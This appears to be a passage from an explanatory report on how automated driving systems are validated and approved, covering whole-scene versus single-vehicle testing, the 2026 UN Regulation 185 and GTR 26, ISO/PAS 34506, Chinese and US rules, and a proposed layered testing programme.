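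Another extension, goal-aware RSS, adds a destination for one vehicle. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) uses the example of a car that has to pull over at a particular place on the hard shoulder. The car must keep safe distances, but it could do that and still drive past the place. The method divides the journey into steps, such as changing to the next lane, and works backwards from the goal to find the conditions from which each step can succeed. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) builds on the same approach for junctions. The guarantee applies only if the starting conditions hold, so it doesn't cover a car that starts too close to the stopping place or has no room to change lanes.

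A tester who checked each car separately against the original RSS rules would pass every car in these jams, because each one is keeping its distance. To find out whether the cars can get moving again, the tester has to run several of them together or prove that they will be able to move at a stated traffic density.

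## How are single-vehicle and whole-scene evidence combined in approvals?

An engineer can run four cars together to see whether they can free themselves from a junction. An approval authority has less freedom because it examines one design from one manufacturer, must treat competitors alike, and in much of the world makes decisions that other countries have to accept. Carmakers, officials and consumer groups disagree about how far an approval should depend on what happens to everyone else in the scene.

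### Should an approval depend on the whole scene?

The main argument for whole-scene validation is that a regulator is responsible for the safety of everyone on the road, including people outside the ego vehicle. The EU's 2022 rules (EUR-Lex) require manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk "to vehicle occupants and other road users". In the earlier left-turn example, those road users include the driver of car C, who ran into car B. An authority that counted only collisions with the ego vehicle would approve the software that set off the crash.

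But a duty to protect everyone does not determine how to test. A driving examiner judges one candidate from inside one car, and can fail that candidate for forcing another driver to brake hard. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, likewise argues that regulators should evaluate an automated driving system as a driver. The comparison is weaker for fleets, because a mistaken approval can put the same fault in thousands of cars, whereas an examiner's mistake affects only one driver.

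Opponents of whole-scene validation reply that authorities approve designs and have no control over traffic. Under *type approval*, the system in Europe and Japan, an authority examines one design and the manufacturer may then sell every vehicle built to it. The authority can make the manufacturer change the car's software, but it can't make the drivers behind the car keep a longer gap. Traffic also differs between countries. A car approved by one party to the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement can be sold in the others without further checks, so evidence from simulated Tokyo traffic might have to support sales in Rome.

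Many of a car's effects on a scene are properties of the car itself. With one ego vehicle and an oracle that checks for more than collisions, a tester can measure how much the car amplifies a slowdown, where it stops after losing its data link, and how much room it leaves an approaching driver. Authorities already measure the noise of single cars to protect people who live beside the road. Other effects depend on the operator, such as what happens when hundreds of cars call 70 remote assistants, and a city or state could require a drill for such situations before it grants a permit. Consumer Reports wants federal rules to preserve state and local officials' power over deployment, partly because those officials already oversee how these vehicles deal with first responders and school zones.

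Another objection concerns fault, since a manufacturer can repair only its own software. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US carmakers' association, opposed an absolute ban in the draft UN rules on causing collisions because other drivers are unpredictable and stopping distances have physical limits. Blame is even harder to assign in a whole scene, and running the scene twice, as VehicleArena does, would not show how a court should divide the damages. But an approval authority needs to know only whether unreasonable driving by the ego vehicle led to the crash. The answer still depends on how realistically the simulated drivers of B and C behave.

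Results must also be repeatable. The Alliance points out that US law requires federal vehicle standards to allow objective, repeatable testing. Single runs in reactive traffic can fail to meet this requirement, as repeated runs in the Tongji University experiment showed. But a failure rate over many runs can be repeatable even when a single run isn't. Suppose a vehicle passes if it fails at most nine of 1,000 runs. A vehicle that fails 0.5% of the time would pass about 97% of tests, and one that fails 2% of the time would pass fewer than 1%. Two laboratories testing the first vehicle would both pass it about 94% of the time. They would have to use the same traffic model, though, and manufacturers could then tune their software to it.

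The hardest objection to meet is that nobody can test a car against another manufacturer's software without having that software. The Alliance worries that what an assessor learns from one company's system could influence the assessment of a competitor's. Even with full access, ten manufacturers make 45 pairs, and each update by one of them would mean testing nine pairs again. A neutral laboratory could run each company's software as a sealed program and exchange only positions and speeds, as DoppelTest does between copies of Apollo. As far as the published rules show, no law or contract obliges competitors to take part. But a manufacturer can already run several copies of its own software together, which is the combination its taxis are most likely to meet in large numbers.

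### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum voted on two identical sets of rules for automated driving systems, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). One, Regulation 185, belongs to the 1958 agreement. The other, Global Technical Regulation 26, belongs to a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition and whose members include the United States, Canada and China. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each signatory to the 1998 agreement then decides through its own national process whether to adopt all or part of a global regulation.

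Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. With 62 parties, 13 objections by the end of January 2027 would block it.

Manufacturers must supply most of the evidence. They need a *safety management system* (audited procedures for finding and controlling risks) and a *safety case* (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough in the conditions it was designed for). They must also monitor the vehicles in service. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on these three elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN Regulation 157, by contrast, sets a formula for which cut-ins a lane keeping system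 must handle without crashing.

The January 2026 draft, as the Alliance quotes it, has short requirements concerning other road users. "The driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause collisions", and the system must drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". Amendments between April and June concerned numbering, fallback and data recording, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), so the sentence on collisions probably remains in the draft.

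Read literally, that sentence covers the crash between B and C, because it is not limited to collisions with the ego vehicle. The guidance SAE International proposed in the spring is less clear. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it calls for a root cause analysis when a collision in real-world or confirmatory testing "involves" the system, and for evidence of a remedy if the system helped to cause it. If an assessor decides that a crash involves only the vehicles that touch, the guidance does not require an analysis of the left turn.

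The rules also require the vehicle to avoid unreasonable disruption of traffic. In April, Britain proposed guidance clarifying that normal interaction is acceptable even if other drivers have to adapt their speed, for example when the vehicle joins from a slip road or waits to turn across oncoming traffic. To judge disruption, an assessor has to know how much others adapted, which fixed scripts cannot show. This requirement is therefore the strongest reason in the rules to use reactive traffic or to watch real traffic on the road. But the word "unreasonable" gives no threshold, so an assessor would still have to decide whether a car that amplifies every dip in speed by 20% is disrupting traffic unreasonably.

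For simulated traffic, the rules focus on whether the tools are credible. A June proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. A manufacturer that used the intelligent driver model would have good reason to disclose that its simulated drivers react without delay. The European Commission's proposed guidance on representativeness calls for a sufficiently broad range of real behaviour by other road users. A broad range is not enough to establish a crash rate, which also depends on how often each behaviour occurs.

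The Commission proposes that coverage be considered in terms of the operating environment, the vehicle's competencies, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules, taken together. The list does not include how the surrounding traffic moves. A manufacturer could cover every type of cut-in with scripted cars alone, and whether that was enough would depend on the claims in its safety case and on the assessor. The Alliance complains that the draft does not specify how many scenarios are enough, which in its view leaves manufacturers with an infinite test space.

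Authorities can check the evidence by running *confirmatory tests*. Under the draft global regulation, each country decides whether to run them. The Commission's proposed guidance lets the assessor choose scenarios in the light of the safety case and run them in simulation where the toolchain is suitable. Some scenarios may fall outside the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. The Alliance would prefer an audit of the manufacturer's own tests, and objects that the draft does not define the scenarios precisely. Leaving them open, however, makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune its software to the test. Consumer Reports wants independent evaluation because it fears that a safety case would otherwise become "a documentation exercise".

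A few confirmatory tests cannot establish that a failure rate is low, but they can undermine a manufacturer's claim that it is. Suppose a manufacturer claims in its safety case that the vehicle fails in one in 10,000 cut-ins of a certain type. If that were true, the chance of any failure in 50 such runs would be only 0.5%, so a single failure would be strong evidence against the claim. If the assessor picks unusually hard cases, the assessor has to compare the results with the manufacturer's figure for those cases.

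### Questions the UN group has postponed

The UN group has until January 2029 to propose amendments. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises several papers from its October session that bear on failures described earlier:

- Britain found requirements that have no specific provisions for assessing them.
- Another British paper suggests new rules on how a vehicle should perform when the remote support it expects does not arrive, as happened to some Waymo cars during the San Francisco power cut.
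- Japan raised the difficulty of reproducing the behaviour of end-to-end AI systems, which would complicate any repeatable test, scripted or not.

In July the drafters also postponed the question of vehicles that contribute to a collision by where they stop, the problem that arose in Wuhan. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agenda for the group's 7–11 December session includes interactions with other road users. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) treats the rules as a beginning rather than the definitive validation of the technology.

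### ISO, China and the United States

In November 2026 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 34506, a method for deciding whether a virtual test environment is trustworthy. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the method assesses how well the simulation performs, how it was developed, and how testers use it. The document can support evidence under Regulation 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements.

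A manufacturer that relies on simulated drivers should expect to justify them under the first heading. Agreement with recordings would be weak evidence by itself, since ReactSim-Bench found that models can match recordings closely and still react poorly. Wayve, a driving-software company that contributed to the ISO document, hopes the document will develop to cover the latest simulation methods.

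China's first mandatory safety standard for self-driving vehicles takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers Level 3 systems, which can hand control back to a driver, and Level 4 systems, which need no human input in designated environments. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that they must be as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver and avoid unnecessary risks to passengers and other road users. This requirement does not settle how a tester should simulate those road users. If the driver of a Level 3 vehicle ignores a request to take over, the vehicle must manoeuvre itself into the safest possible state. After the stoppage in Wuhan, judging which state is safest clearly has to include the risk to traffic behind a stopped car.

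The United States does not approve vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes if it finds a defect or a breach of the standards. According to Claims Journal, the agency plans rules on "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, and its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a vehicle complies. Scripted traffic suits that aim because a manufacturer can run the same script before the regulator does. Such tests could still protect people outside the tested car. For example, Morrison has asked companies to stop their cars from obstructing emergency crews, and a tester could script an arriving fire engine and measure how long the car takes to clear its path.

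NHTSA is also collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance. The proposed topics include dealing with emergency crews, remote assistance and advanced testing methods.

### A programme in layers

The UN rules group tests by whether they are run in simulation, on a track or on the road. A developer could also group them by how the surrounding traffic moves, and use each kind of test to look for the failures it can reveal.

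| Evidence | When to collect it | Failures it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted traffic | Every software release | Late braking, missed hazards, old faults that return |
| Reactive traffic | Before a release goes on the road | Forcing others to brake, failing to merge, relying on courtesy |
| Several copies of the software | When planning software changes or the fleet grows | Deadlocks and manoeuvres that only copies provoke in each other |
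| Fleet drills | Before a service opens or expands | Server outages, too few remote assistants |
| Monitoring on the road | Throughout service | Situations that nobody thought to test |

The left turn in front of car B shows how the layers of evidence combine. A scripted test can establish whether the ego vehicle left B enough room, provided the oracle checks right of way as well as collisions. Reactive traffic can then show how hard B brakes and whether C hits it. If B also runs the software under test, a multi-vehicle run can show whether the two cars hesitate in the same way. On the road, the operator can count how often its cars make drivers with right of way brake hard.

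Each layer needs its own pass mark, because 10,000 passed cut-ins do not make up for one recurring deadlock, and a single average would hide the deadlock. Engineers can still use results from one layer to create tests for another, for example by turning a crash between copies of the driving system into a scripted test.

Road data can also correct the traffic model. Suppose the simulator predicts that the ego vehicle will force another driver to brake hard once every 10,000 miles. A fleet that covers 50 million miles in a quarter should then record about 5,000 such events. If it records 10,000, the difference is too large to be chance, and either the simulated drivers are too accommodating or the vehicle behaves differently on the road.

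Existing programmes contain parts of this scheme. Waymo combines a fixed set of scenarios with exploratory simulation and track tests. Liu and colleagues, who tested Autoware on 14 skills, propose a driver licensing test of such skills in controlled scenarios, followed by a driving intelligence test that estimates how often the vehicle gets into dangerous situations in simulated natural traffic. The UN rules add monitoring after sale by requiring manufacturers to report critical and significant events, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Tests with several copies seem to have less support outside research, judging by the carmaker's engineers consulted by Song and colleagues.

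Monitoring works only if reports contain enough information. Consumer Reports wants companies to report whether remote staff were involved and how many miles were driven, because crash rates cannot be calculated without mileage. NHTSA asked in 2026 to renew its reporting requirements in a shorter form that focuses on safety-critical information.

Near misses provide more data than crashes, but they are a noisy signal. The European Commission tested simple indicators on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, distance to the vehicle ahead correctly identified the crash 88% of the time, and time to collision 83%. Because normal driving is far more common than crashes, most alarms from either indicator would be false.

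Both indicators describe the ego vehicle's position in traffic, so they might not register a collision between B and C. But the ego vehicle's sensors might record B's emergency braking, and an operator could report every such case, whether or not a crash followed.
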